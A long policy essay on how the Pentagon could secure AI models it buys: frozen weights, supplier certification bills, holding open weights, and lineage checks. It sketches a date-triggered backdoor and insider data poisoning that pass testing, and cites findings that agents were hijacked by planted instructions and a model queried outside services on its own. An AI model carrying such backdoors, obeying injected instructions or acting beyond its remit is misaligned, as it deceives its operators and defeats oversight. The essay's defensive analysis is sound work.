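Henderson, the third judge in the D.C. Circuit case, thought the newer statute should have led to the same result. At the May hearing she called the designation a "spectacular overreach". Citing the wording of section 4713, she said that "for the life of me" she did not see the evidence, Law & Crime reported. In her September dissent she argued that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" further than Congress intended, according to PJ Media.

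Whether a frozen copy has any legal value depends on what "manipulate" means. On the majority's reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Those refusals are in the weights, so freezing the weights preserves them, and DoD could test the file for a year without reducing the statutory risk. If "manipulate" requires subversion or deception, as Henderson thought, the question becomes whether the supplier can change something without the customer's knowledge. A fixed copy and a test before every replacement address that directly, though incompletely.

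Many people outside the court agreed with Henderson. The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen amicus briefs (arguments from people who are not parties to the case) for Anthropic and one for the government. Signatories of the briefs for Anthropic include former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing for themselves. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, filed with three other industry groups.

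Lin's order in the California case gives the main points of two such briefs. Trade associations representing government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. They also feared that DoD could do the same to any of them without findings or a process. These points concern the harm from excluding a supplier on grounds of trust, which Lin weighed in Anthropic's favor, and not whether Claude Gov was safe.

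In the other brief, thirty-eight employees of large AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would chill debate among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". In January Amodei had told DoD that the limits Anthropic proposed came from its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Whether or not the limits were justified, such a warning shows testers where to look. If suppliers learn that they can lose a contract over such warnings, the next one may keep quiet about what its model does badly, and the buyer will have less information to guide its testing.

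### How far the evidence goes

No independent party has publicly checked Ramasamy's account. Lin accepted it because the government offered no evidence against it, and a judge deciding a case on the written record generally treats an uncontested fact as settled. She used the declaration as background on how the technology works and said her conclusion under section 3252 did not depend on it.

Still, the government's silence is some evidence that Anthropic had no live access to Claude Gov. DoD and its contractors run the networks in question, so their engineers could have looked for a connection to Anthropic, and the government's lawyers had every reason to present one. Instead, the lawyers dropped the claim and even cited Ramasamy's description of DoD's testing in support of their own side. Anthropic's lack of live access seems about as well established as it can be without an inspection.

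A later remark by the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, seems to conflict with this. At the May hearing, she told the appeals judges it was "clear that Anthropic has the technical capability to interfere with" DoD's use of the model in critical operations, according to JBizNews' *Appeals Court Judge Slams Pentagon’s Anthropic Blacklisting as ‘Spectacular Overreach’*. Her words could refer to a live connection or to restrictions that Anthropic trains into a later version. Only the second meaning fits the government's position by the time of the ruling.

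The evidence that DoD's tests are good enough is much weaker. Ramasamy described the kind of testing DoD does, but the prompts, pass marks and results are not public, so an outsider can't tell whether the testers asked each version 200 questions or 200,000, or whether any version ever failed. The government mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim that it had found anything, which is mildly reassuring. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate, but that does not establish that they would catch a determined saboteur.

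The testers may also be less independent than they sound. Ramasamy counted cloud providers among them, though none are named in Lin's summary. Amazon Web Services, which joined Anthropic in offering Claude to defense agencies, owns at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock, according to the ownership disclosure in the brief Anthropic filed in April. A test by Amazon would still be useful, since Amazon has its own reputation with DoD to protect, but a buyer worried about the supplier's motives would not want to rely on it alone.

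The strongest objection to this view comes from Lin herself, who wrote that many of DoD's IT suppliers could use an update to try to plant unwanted functions "without detection". She was making a point in Anthropic's favor, that a risk common to the whole industry is no reason to single out one firm. That is a persuasive legal argument, but the engineering risk still leaves a buyer with reason to worry. Lin did not say that suppliers would succeed, but if DoD's tests reliably caught hidden changes, there would be little reason to concede the risk.

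Freezing the file doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights. Suppose Tern trained 4.1 Gov to count ships correctly unless the prompt contains a date after September 1, and in that case to leave out one company's vessels. The navy tests the model in the spring and finds nothing wrong. On September 2, the analyst starts getting false totals from the same weights that passed. Ramasamy's statement that a deployed model cannot change on its own would still be true. The tests would have exposed the backdoor only if the testers had tried a later date.

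A frozen copy also keeps its faults. If 4.1 Gov wrongly refuses to summarize intercepted messages about attacks, the navy must either keep working with that fault or test a new version. With a new version every four months and three months of testing for each, the test team would spend nine months of every year testing, and the analyst would always be using a model at least three months old. DoD might shorten the tests to keep up with its rivals, but each cut would remove some of the assurance they provide.

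Ramasamy could speak only for what Anthropic can do. A contractor that hosts the model can still replace the file or edit the system prompt. Not every supplier offers the arrangement he described, either. Where the supplier runs the filters, as OpenAI says it does for DoD, the answers can change even if the weights are frozen.

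## The view that suppliers must be certified and report on their own security

Freezing the weights protects the navy against changes after delivery, but someone may have tampered with the model before then. Suppose an engineer at Tern works for a foreign intelligence service and can add training data for government models. He adds 2,000 doctored shipping reports before Tern trains 4.2 Gov. The navy tests the file, finds nothing wrong and installs it. Tern's chief executive, who has accepted every clause DoD asked for, doesn't know what the engineer did.

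Ordinary security measures, such as a background check or a rule that a second person approve every change to the training data, might have stopped him. Some members of Congress and some acquisition specialists want DoD to require such measures of every AI supplier. DoD would set the requirements, someone would check that companies meet them, and companies would have to report incidents.

These rules would apply to all suppliers, whatever they think of DoD's operations. Anthropic and OpenAI would answer the same questions about who can alter their weights, and DoD could compare the answers. Common rules would also help careful companies. A laboratory that restricts access to its training systems probably works a little more slowly than its rivals, and it loses business if buyers don't ask about security. However, most of the evidence about a laboratory's security comes from the laboratory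 itself.

### Section 1513

Congress wrote part of this approach into law in December 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its annual defense policy law. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that DoD acquires, and then to make it binding on contractors.

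The duty falls on any company whose agreement with DoD involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting that AI, regardless of contract size. For Tern 4.1 Gov, it would cover Tern and the cloud provider that holds the 800-gigabyte file, if each has its own agreement with DoD. Read literally, the definition leaves out a laboratory that sells only through a prime contractor, though DoD could use contract clauses to extend the duty to such suppliers. The covered technology includes the weights, the source code, the training data and methods, and the software that evaluators use to judge whether a system is trustworthy. Including that software makes sense because a saboteur who rigs the tests could make a compromised system pass.

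The framework must cover counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements should be stricter where theft or tampering could do more damage. The most capable systems come first, and the strictest level should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence and military command. The item on insider threats mentions only DoD's own workforce. The engineer at Tern would come under the items on poisoned data and tampering, but Congress did not tell DoD to look at how Tern vets its staff.

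Congress also gave DoD reasons to keep the requirements light. The rules should be "narrowly tailored" to what each contractor does, so a host would be responsible for storage and access but not for training data. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. A secretary who wants to move quickly could use that clause to justify very light requirements.

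Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy lieutenant, treats the framework as due within 180 days, but Congress set that period only for a status update to its defense committees, due on June 16, 2026. There is no public sign of the update, though DoD may have sent it to the committees without publishing it. Section 1512 of the same act also gave DoD until August 31 to send Congress a broader review of how it secures AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026).

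### A certification program on hold

Congress told DoD to build the framework onto existing programs and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, a contractor that handles sensitive unclassified data must meet a list of security practices. For some contracts the company assesses itself, and for others an outside firm or the government does. DoD puts the requirement into contracts through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, its book of purchasing rules and standard clauses. If DoD adds an AI security clause there, Tern will have to comply to win the work.

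CMMC began with a provision in the authorization act for fiscal year 2020, and DoD did not complete the rules until the autumn of 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. If the AI framework took as long, it would bind contractors around the autumn of 2031. By then Tern, with a new version every four months, would have delivered about seventeen more models.

On July 13, 2026, DoD suspended Phase II of CMMC, which was due to begin on November 10 and would have made outside assessments a condition of many more contracts. A task force is reviewing the program to reduce its burden on companies, and the self-assessments of Phase I continue, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that DoD stopped partly because businesses were struggling to meet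 the standards already in force. For now, DoD is relying on self-assessments by companies, many of which seem to find the standards hard to meet.

Two sections of the authorization act are in tension. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, written before the act passed, describes section 866, which requires DoD to standardize its cybersecurity requirements and cut the rules that apply only to particular contracts. One common AI standard could satisfy both sections. But section 866 also calls for central approval of new cybersecurity rules, so an official who wants to add one would have to persuade another office.

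CMMC may also be an awkward base for certifying AI suppliers, because its main purpose is to keep sensitive documents on contractors' networks from leaking. Tern could protect every document and still ship weights with a backdoor. An AI extension would need different questions, about who can change the training data and how anyone would notice a change.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 includes some of those questions. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced the bill on September 29, 2026. It focuses on the suppliers' own people and systems.

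The bill would cover companies that meet two conditions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company must have, or be seeking, DoD AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. A contractor that does no research would therefore be covered if its contracts for a product built on Tern's model reached $100 million. A firm with only a $40 million contract would not be covered, however sensitive its work.

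*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require covered companies to tell DoD who has access to model weights and training. They would describe how they vet staff, control access and guard against theft or tampering, and would disclose known or suspected espionage, sabotage and unauthorized access. They would also report on the models' own conduct, including past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. Companies would submit this information with each contract bid and certify at least every 90 days that it is still accurate and complete.

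Urgent matters would have shorter deadlines. A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model, counted from the day it discovers that the problem is material. After a report of an acute risk, the secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

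Suppose Tern's engineer adds his doctored reports on March 1. On April 1, Tern honestly certifies that it knows of no sabotage. On April 20, a colleague finds strange entries in the access log. If Tern immediately treats this as an acute risk, DoD hears by April 23, 53 days after the sabotage. If Tern treats it as a possible vulnerability and decides only on April 30 that it is material, DoD may not hear until May 7. If nobody reads the log, Tern reports nothing. The deadlines shorten the time between the supplier's discovery and DoD's, but they don't ensure that the supplier discovers the sabotage, and the supplier decides what is material.

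The regular certifications would let DoD question changes before anything has gone wrong. If Tern reports in January that 14 people can alter the weights and in April that 60 can, DoD can ask why. DoD could also compare Tern's reports with its competitors' to get some idea of what is normal in the industry.

Banks gave his reasons in an October 7 letter to Hegseth and the White House budget director, Russell Vought. He warned that an insider could reveal how the military uses a model, steal its weights or insert backdoors, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. His example was a former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage for taking confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit businesses based in China. That case is good evidence that insiders steal, but not that they tamper with models, and the letter identified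 no new incident at the companies that work with DoD.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and appears to have gone no further by early December. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the senators would have to attach it to another bill soon or reintroduce it in the next Congress. If it passed, DoD would have 180 days to write the regulations.

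A milder House proposal from June, Jackson (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have DoD write guidance on insider threats for any contractor that develops or runs the department's AI and has access to the models or the systems behind them. The proposal has no minimum contract size, so it would cover small firms that the Senate bill leaves out. The guidance might help companies that already take insider threats seriously, but the proposal specifies that no contractor has to adopt any of it.

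### What DoD already asks for

DoD doesn't need a new statute to ask a supplier these questions. Its 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity, which gives models a lighter assessment than the systems that host them, also lists dozens of security controls, several of which bear directly on whether a model is intact. For Tern 4.1 Gov, these would mean recording where the model came from, checking that it is genuine and unaltered, and running integrity checks that raise an alarm if the file changes. Before any change, somebody would test and document it, and two people would have to authorize it. The host would keep earlier versions so that it could restore one.

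The guide also tells DoD organizations to hold outside suppliers to the same security standards as their own and lists agreements under which suppliers must report problems. The evidence file should include a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a product. If a component turns out to have a flaw, the host can use the list to see at once whether it is affected.

If applied, the guide's controls would cover much of what section 1513 calls for, but they are only suggestions. The Department of Defense leaves it to "stakeholders to select which ones to apply" and lets each organization set its own tolerance for risk. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems in operation. In some cases the responsible official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if the reasons are documented. Two headquarters could therefore both follow the guide while running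 the same copy of Tern 4.1 Gov, one with daily integrity checks and the other with a yearly review.

Flexibility is useful because a chatbot that answers questions about leave doesn't need the protection of a targeting system. But it also means the guide gives little assurance to anyone outside the organization, because a commander who receives a summary from another headquarters can't know which controls that headquarters chose. An integrity check relies on signatures and build records, so it would pass the version that the engineer had already spoiled.

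### A list of ingredients and three levels of approval

Courtney's paper, which the Naval Postgraduate School published in April 2026, tries to turn such suggestions into a routine. He proposes an AI bill of materials that would travel with every model. It would have seven parts:

- a description of the model, with its origin, performance and known biases
- a description of the training and test data, with known gaps
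- a record of how the developer produced the model, including intermediate versions
- a list of any earlier models or weights from third parties that it contains
- a list of the software it depends on
- the results of security tests in which testers attack the model
- the government's rights to use each part

The list of earlier models is probably the most useful part for security. Suppose Tern built 4.1 Gov partly on a model from another company, and researchers find next year that somebody poisoned that model. If DoD had a bill of materials for every system, it could find the affected ones in an afternoon instead of asking each supplier and waiting.

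However, the supplier fills in most of the list. If Tern's engineer hides doctored reports in an approved dataset, the dataset still appears under its usual name. DoD could check the entry by repeating the training and comparing results, but this would be far too expensive for a frontier model. The list therefore makes an honest supplier's product much easier to manage but offers little protection against a dishonest supplier.

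Courtney's second proposal would match the length of approval to the risk. Low-risk uses, such as chatbots and document summaries, would get an automated review within 72 hours. For intelligence analysis, logistics and maintenance, one military service would certify a model and the others would accept it after a 15-day review. Targeting and autonomous weapons would go through the full process, in which developers and testers build a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. A joint board under DoD's chief digital and AI officer would run the scheme.

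This scheme fits software with a single purpose better than it fits a language model. The same Tern 4.1 Gov can summarize a travel policy and assess forty merchant ships. If it enters through the 72-hour route as a document summarizer, an analyst may well start using it for intelligence work because she already has it. The scheme would need either a technical barrier between the uses or a single level for all of them, set by the likely use with the strictest requirements.

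Courtney also found that neither Congress nor Hegseth had made red-teaming a formal part of DoD's standard testing. A model could pass its performance tests and still fail under a deliberate attack, so he wants red-teaming to be required before approval. He gives no cost estimates for his proposals. He expects the services to resist a joint board, and he doubts that the Navy's testers would accept a ruling that an Army-certified model is good enough at sea.

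### Speed against checking

In his January 9 memorandum, Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms and told DoD to have the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. According to Courtney, approvals in all three services routinely take three to six months or longer. If a review of Tern 4.1 Gov took six months, Tern would have released 4.2 Gov two months before the review ended.

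One way to close that gap is to waive some requirements. The memorandum created a monthly board that can waive those not set by statute, which probably include much of the tailoring guide. This is a good argument for legislation, because the board cannot waive a duty that Congress has written into law. The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so officials who read it are unlikely to reward a reviewer who asks for another month.

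The agreements of May 2026 show that the pressure to deploy AI was stronger than the pressure to set security rules first. On May 1 DoD announced that eight companies could deploy their AI on networks at IL6 and IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still settling their contracts. DoD did not announce when the models would be available. The section 1513 update was not due for another six weeks, so the companies joined before DoD had published any of the security rules that Congress wanted for them.

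The suppliers may still have been examined, since the hosting systems need authorization and companies that handle classified work need clearances. But DoD hasn't said what it asked the eight companies about insiders, training data or changes to their models, so an outsider can't tell whether the approvals rested on a close inspection or only a signed statement. Some of the eight also offer models whose weights are public, and asking who has access to those weights has little meaning.

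DoD has written standard contract language on AI bias but, as far as the public record shows, none that would tell buyers if somebody altered a model. On December 11, 2025, a week before the authorization act became law, the White House budget office told agencies to put the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into their contracts for language models. By October 2026 DoD had issued standard language for this, as described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor must respond within 15 business days to a written notice that an output appears to break the principles. Officials may also ask how the company trained and evaluated its model and which safeguards affect its answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because a security standard is harder to write than a rule about neutrality.

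Civilian agencies have moved further on that point. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued a clause in September for purchases of language models that handle government data. It covers notices of model changes and security incidents, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The contractor remains responsible even when another company controls the model. But a contractor can show that it has checked its subcontractors by collecting their written assurances and existing audit papers. If Tern assures the host and the host assures the agency, both assurances may rest on the same unchecked statement by Tern.

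### Who would check the reports

Self-reports are useful. Tern knows its own access lists better than any visitor could. A company that knowingly gives the government a false certification to win a contract risks heavy damages under the False Claims Act, so its lawyers have a strong reason to ask questions internally. Most security failures are probably mistakes that the company would rather fix than hide, and a reporting rule would bring many of them to DoD's attention.

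The threat of damages is less effective when the company doesn't know the truth or has a lot to lose by telling it. A supplier that reports a near miss gives DoD a reason to prefer a competitor. After the designation of Anthropic, a cautious general counsel may also wonder whether DoD will treat a frank report about a model's odd behavior as proof of a supply chain risk. If DoD wants full reports, it will have to show suppliers that they won't lose contracts for reporting honestly.

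DoD therefore needs someone other than the supplier to check security, and none of the candidates is ready. CMMC's outside assessors mostly examine company networks, and the phase that would have given them much more work is on hold. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that independent AI testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The authorization act also requires DoD to create a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to policy analysts Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. Courtney gives June 2027 as the date for that framework, which he thinks is too late for projects already under way.

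A bill that Gottheimer introduced on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, would put the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and communications security service, in charge of reviewing powerful models. Developers would have to give the agency access before release and again after any substantial modification, for 30 days with a possible extension of 30 more. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up only a voluntary version of this review and ruled out compulsory licensing. Under the bill, the NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, so a model that undercounts one company's ships could still pass.

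To address the case of the engineer at Tern, an inspector with a clearance would visit the laboratory, compare the access list with the people who actually logged in, and pick fifty changes to the training data to see who approved each one. She might well find that the engineer had approved his own changes. That would be a reason to examine 4.2 Gov more closely, but it would not show how the 2,000 reports had affected it.

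## The view that the military should hold the model weights itself

An inspector can enter Tern's laboratory only if Tern lets her in, and she can't be there every day. Some officials and technology executives would rather make the military less dependent on the supplier by having the military keep the weights of the models it uses, run them on machines it controls, and decide when to change them.

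The simplest way for the military to hold the weights itself is to use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. DoD could also negotiate for its own copy of a closed model, but the contract would still govern how it used that copy. Claude Gov ran on systems Anthropic couldn't access, yet Anthropic's usage terms still applied, and DoD and Anthropic fell out over them. Many open-weight models come with a standard software license that allows any use and that the developer can't revoke as long as the user complies with it.

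### Michael's argument and the open-model agreements

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, came to the issue because he feared losing a supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported in March that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and that they might lose access to it. On May 1 Michael told CNBC that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". As Breaking Defense quotes him, DoD had therefore signed up makers of open models, "a new effort here at the department", as well as sellers of closed ones, to get "diversity of supply". According to Vincent, he told reporters in September that using a single model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

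These remarks support having several suppliers more clearly than they support holding the weights. If DoD rents four closed models, it can manage without one, but each company can still withdraw or change its next version. Michael's worry about falling behind even counts against open models, which trail the best closed ones.

TechSpot interprets DoD's choice of two of the eight companies in the May agreements, NVIDIA and Reflection AI, as a push toward open models. NVIDIA's agreement centers on using its Nemotron family of open models for agents. Palantir plans to run Nemotron on air-gapped networks, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. Reflection AI, a startup founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had not released a model when DoD announced the agreement to put the startup's technology on its most sensitive networks. Reflection unveiled its first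 model, Beam, on October 5 and published the weights on October 16, five months after the agreement (Deutscher 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*).

The chief executives of NVIDIA and Reflection, which both have products to sell, argue for openness. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA has said that open models improve safety and security. Misha Laskin of Reflection argues that a customer can "own intelligence" only if it is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). In a commentary for Federal News Network, technology policy researcher Roslyn Layton argues that government operators, auditors and elected officials must be able to examine military AI because it will shape life-and-death decisions. She writes that a closed model from a dominant vendor limits what they can see.

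### What the holder of the file can do

Suppose Tern had published the weights of Tern 4.1 under an open license, and the naval headquarters had downloaded them. If Tern went bankrupt in June, the analyst could keep using the same model in July. If the model refused to summarize intercepted messages about attacks, the navy's engineers could train it further on a few thousand examples instead of waiting for Tern 4.2. They would then have a new model version to test. Along with Beam, Reflection published tools that measure how such changes affect Beam's abilities and safeguards.

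The navy could also test a downloaded copy without anyone outside the headquarters seeing its questions. A supplier that runs its own model might see them and learn what the testers worry about. The testers could also record the calculations inside the model as it answers, which a customer with access only to the finished text can't do.

Publishing the weights also makes it harder to sabotage a single customer. If the navy's file differed from the one that universities and companies had downloaded, comparing the two would reveal the difference. A saboteur at Tern would have to tamper with the version that everybody uses, and any of those users might notice. A private government version like Claude Gov has no public copy to compare it with.

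These benefits go to whoever holds the weights. If Palantir hosts Nemotron, DoD is free of the developer's control but still depends on a contractor.

### What the file leaves unknown

Reading Beam's 501 billion weights reveals no more about its behavior than reading a closed model's weights would, although Layton calls open-weight models "inspectable". The weights also contain no readable record of the training data. According to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), Reflection selected 23.8 trillion tokens from the web, public data and licensed private datasets. A buyer can learn the broad categories from this description, but not whether somebody slipped 2,000 doctored shipping reports into the data.

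Some of a model's behaviors appear only in use. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam, when given access to the web, began to query other language models and to call services that turn images of documents into text. Its browsing had improved during a stage of training that included no browsing tasks. These behaviors would achieve little on an air-gapped network, but on a connected one, an agent that used an outside service to read a scanned report could send the report outside the network.

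Publishing the weights helps attackers too. A foreign intelligence service could download Beam and spend months looking for inputs that mislead it, and those inputs might still work after DoD trained the model further. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) cites research showing that adversarial prompts that work on a published model transfer better to models derived from it than prompts found on unrelated models do. To attack a closed model, the service would need to steal the weights or use whatever access the supplier sells.

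### How one model descends from another

Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that most developers start from an existing one. They may fine-tune it (continue its training on new data), merge the weights of several models, or use distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's outputs. Reflection used distillation to build Beam, combining its main model with a separate safety model trained from the same starting point. A model's lineage is this history, and the model it starts from is the base model.

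Lineage matters to DoD because a base model's faults and tendencies can pass to everything built on it, but a buyer often has only the seller's word for a model's lineage. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face let developers name a base model, but Ogawa and colleagues note that the entry is optional and nobody verifies it. Errors can be accidental, for example when someone re-uploads another developer's model without the original description. They can also be deliberate, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *Ghost in the Transformer* that some developers falsely claim to have trained a model from scratch when it clearly derives from a public one.

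Cursor, which sells AI coding software, promoted its new Composer 2 model as a frontier-level system without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In March 2026, a user on X found traces of Kimi in the product, and Cursor then confirmed the connection (Çelebi, 2026, *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5*). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base (eWeek, 2026, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). That figure doesn't show how much of Kimi's behavior remained, since Cursor's training adjusted Kimi's weights.

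Cursor started from Kimi's weights again for Composer 2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data Cursor added in training as undisclosed. None of this suggests that Cursor or Moonshot planted anything harmful. Cursor may have thought that a Chinese base would put off customers, or that its own additions were what mattered. A defense contractor could have the same reasons to keep quiet about where a ship-tracking assistant came from.

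### Checking a model's ancestry

A buyer who holds the weights can check the seller's account of where a model came from. Wang and colleagues compute a compact fingerprint from the weights and report that it survives fine-tuning and the removal of parts of the model. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method that also compares weights directly. In benchmark tests, it separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly, even after the weights were rounded. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models.

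Those are good results on a small set of cases, and they only cover models with compatible structures. The buyer also needs the weights of the suspected parent, so they could not detect a model derived from an unpublished base model. Thakur and Khoury's method correctly classes a distilled model as unrelated to the model it imitates, because its weights do not come from that model, but it may still have learned that model's habits.

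The task is harder without the weights. Ogawa and colleagues use the probabilities that a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises these probabilities for the training examples, and later descendants keep some of the increase. If model A assigns unusually high probabilities to shipping reports, and model B does so for both shipping reports and port records, B is more likely to be A's child than A's parent, because B has learned what A learned and more.

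In 25 small family trees, the method identified the correct parent 74 percent of the time, against about 17 percent for guessing in a typical tree of seven models. But the researchers had the actual training examples, a list of every task used in the tree, and all the models in it. A seller that wanted to hide a base model would be unlikely to supply these. Other methods use only a model's answers. *Stemma* (2026) describes one that reduces answers to a limited set of choices so that differences in wording matter less.

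### Chinese models and the bans

Chinese base models are the most sensitive for DoD. Chinese laboratories led open-weight AI for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, so a developer looking for a strong free base will often find a Chinese one.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for getting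 around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

An analyst's agent could easily encounter planted instructions in captured or foreign documents, so the hijacking result is a practical reason to avoid these models. Careless safety training would produce the same result, so it is not evidence of sabotage. CAISI tested versions from 2025, and DeepSeek's newer models may behave differently.

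Holding the weights solves part of the problem. A copy of DeepSeek on an air-gapped network can't send prompts to China. It would still give answers its Chinese developers had shaped, and an analyst might not notice a slant in a summary about the South China Sea.

Congress barred DeepSeek's AI from DoD systems in the defense authorization act of December 2025, the same law that contains section 1513. Officials can easily enforce the ban against a product called DeepSeek, but to enforce it against a contractor's ship-tracking assistant, they must know which model the contractor started from. A ban on Chinese models therefore depends on reliable lineage records or lineage tests.

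### The capability gap

Bans also prevent DoD from using the strongest open models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and estimated that the model lagged the best US models by about eight months. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and some of them were not public.

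The size of the gap depends on the task. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5.

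The American open models that DoD can use are weaker still, at least for coding. On one test of software work, Reflection's Beam scored 44.4, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 74.2. Beam did about as well as GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that reached only step 11 on the simulated network. Reflection reported Beam's scores itself, and no outside tester had confirmed them when it announced the model. So the open models DoD can use are probably more than eight months behind the best closed models in coding and cyber operations.

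Last year's model may be good enough for an analyst who needs to know which of forty ships switched off their transmitters, and its reliability under DoD's control may matter more than extra ability. A cyber unit facing an opponent with a newer model would care more about ability. DoD's current mix of open and closed models suits these different needs reasonably well, but DoD holds the weights only for the uses where it least needs the best performance.

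### Computing and staff

Running an open model is affordable for a large organization. At 16 bits per weight, Beam takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight in a standard AI server could hold the model with a little room to spare. At 4 bits per weight, two chips would be enough. Serving many people at once takes far more chips, and DoD said in May that over 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil.

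Most users can't afford to produce the next version of a model. Reflection spent four weeks on just one stage of Beam's training, using about 10,500 chips. That is about seven million chip-hours, or $21 million at $3 per chip-hour. DoD could afford that, but it would also need the training data, the software and the researchers, and the companies that employ those researchers compete hard to keep them. Light retraining for a particular task costs much less.

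Staff who can run a model well are easier to find than people who can build one, but a headquarters still needs them. Deutscher notes that adapting a model to the software that serves it can take considerable work, and Reflection supplied ready-made settings for several popular programs to reduce that work. Even CAISI, which tests models, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its own installation. A naval headquarters that skipped this check might blame the model for a mistake in the headquarters' own settings.

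DoD can keep Beam for as long as it likes, but without a training program of its own, it must go to Reflection or a competitor for a better model. Reflection has already started training Beam's successor, which the navy would receive with the same incomplete account of its training data.

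## Is the model in service the one that was evaluated?

Suppose the navy's testers spent three months on Tern 4.1 Gov and accepted it. The analyst now sends her question about the forty ships to a machine in a data center she has never visited, and the reply appears under the name "Tern 4.1 Gov". That name comes from a line in the host's settings, so it would stay the same if a technician loaded a different model file without changing that line.

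### What "the same model" means

In the strictest sense, two models are the same if all 400 billion weights are identical. By that standard, a copy whose weights the host has rounded to 4 bits is a different model, though Tern and the host might both still call it Tern 4.1 Gov. Two copies with the same weights and number format can also run with different settings, such as a higher temperature or a longer system prompt.

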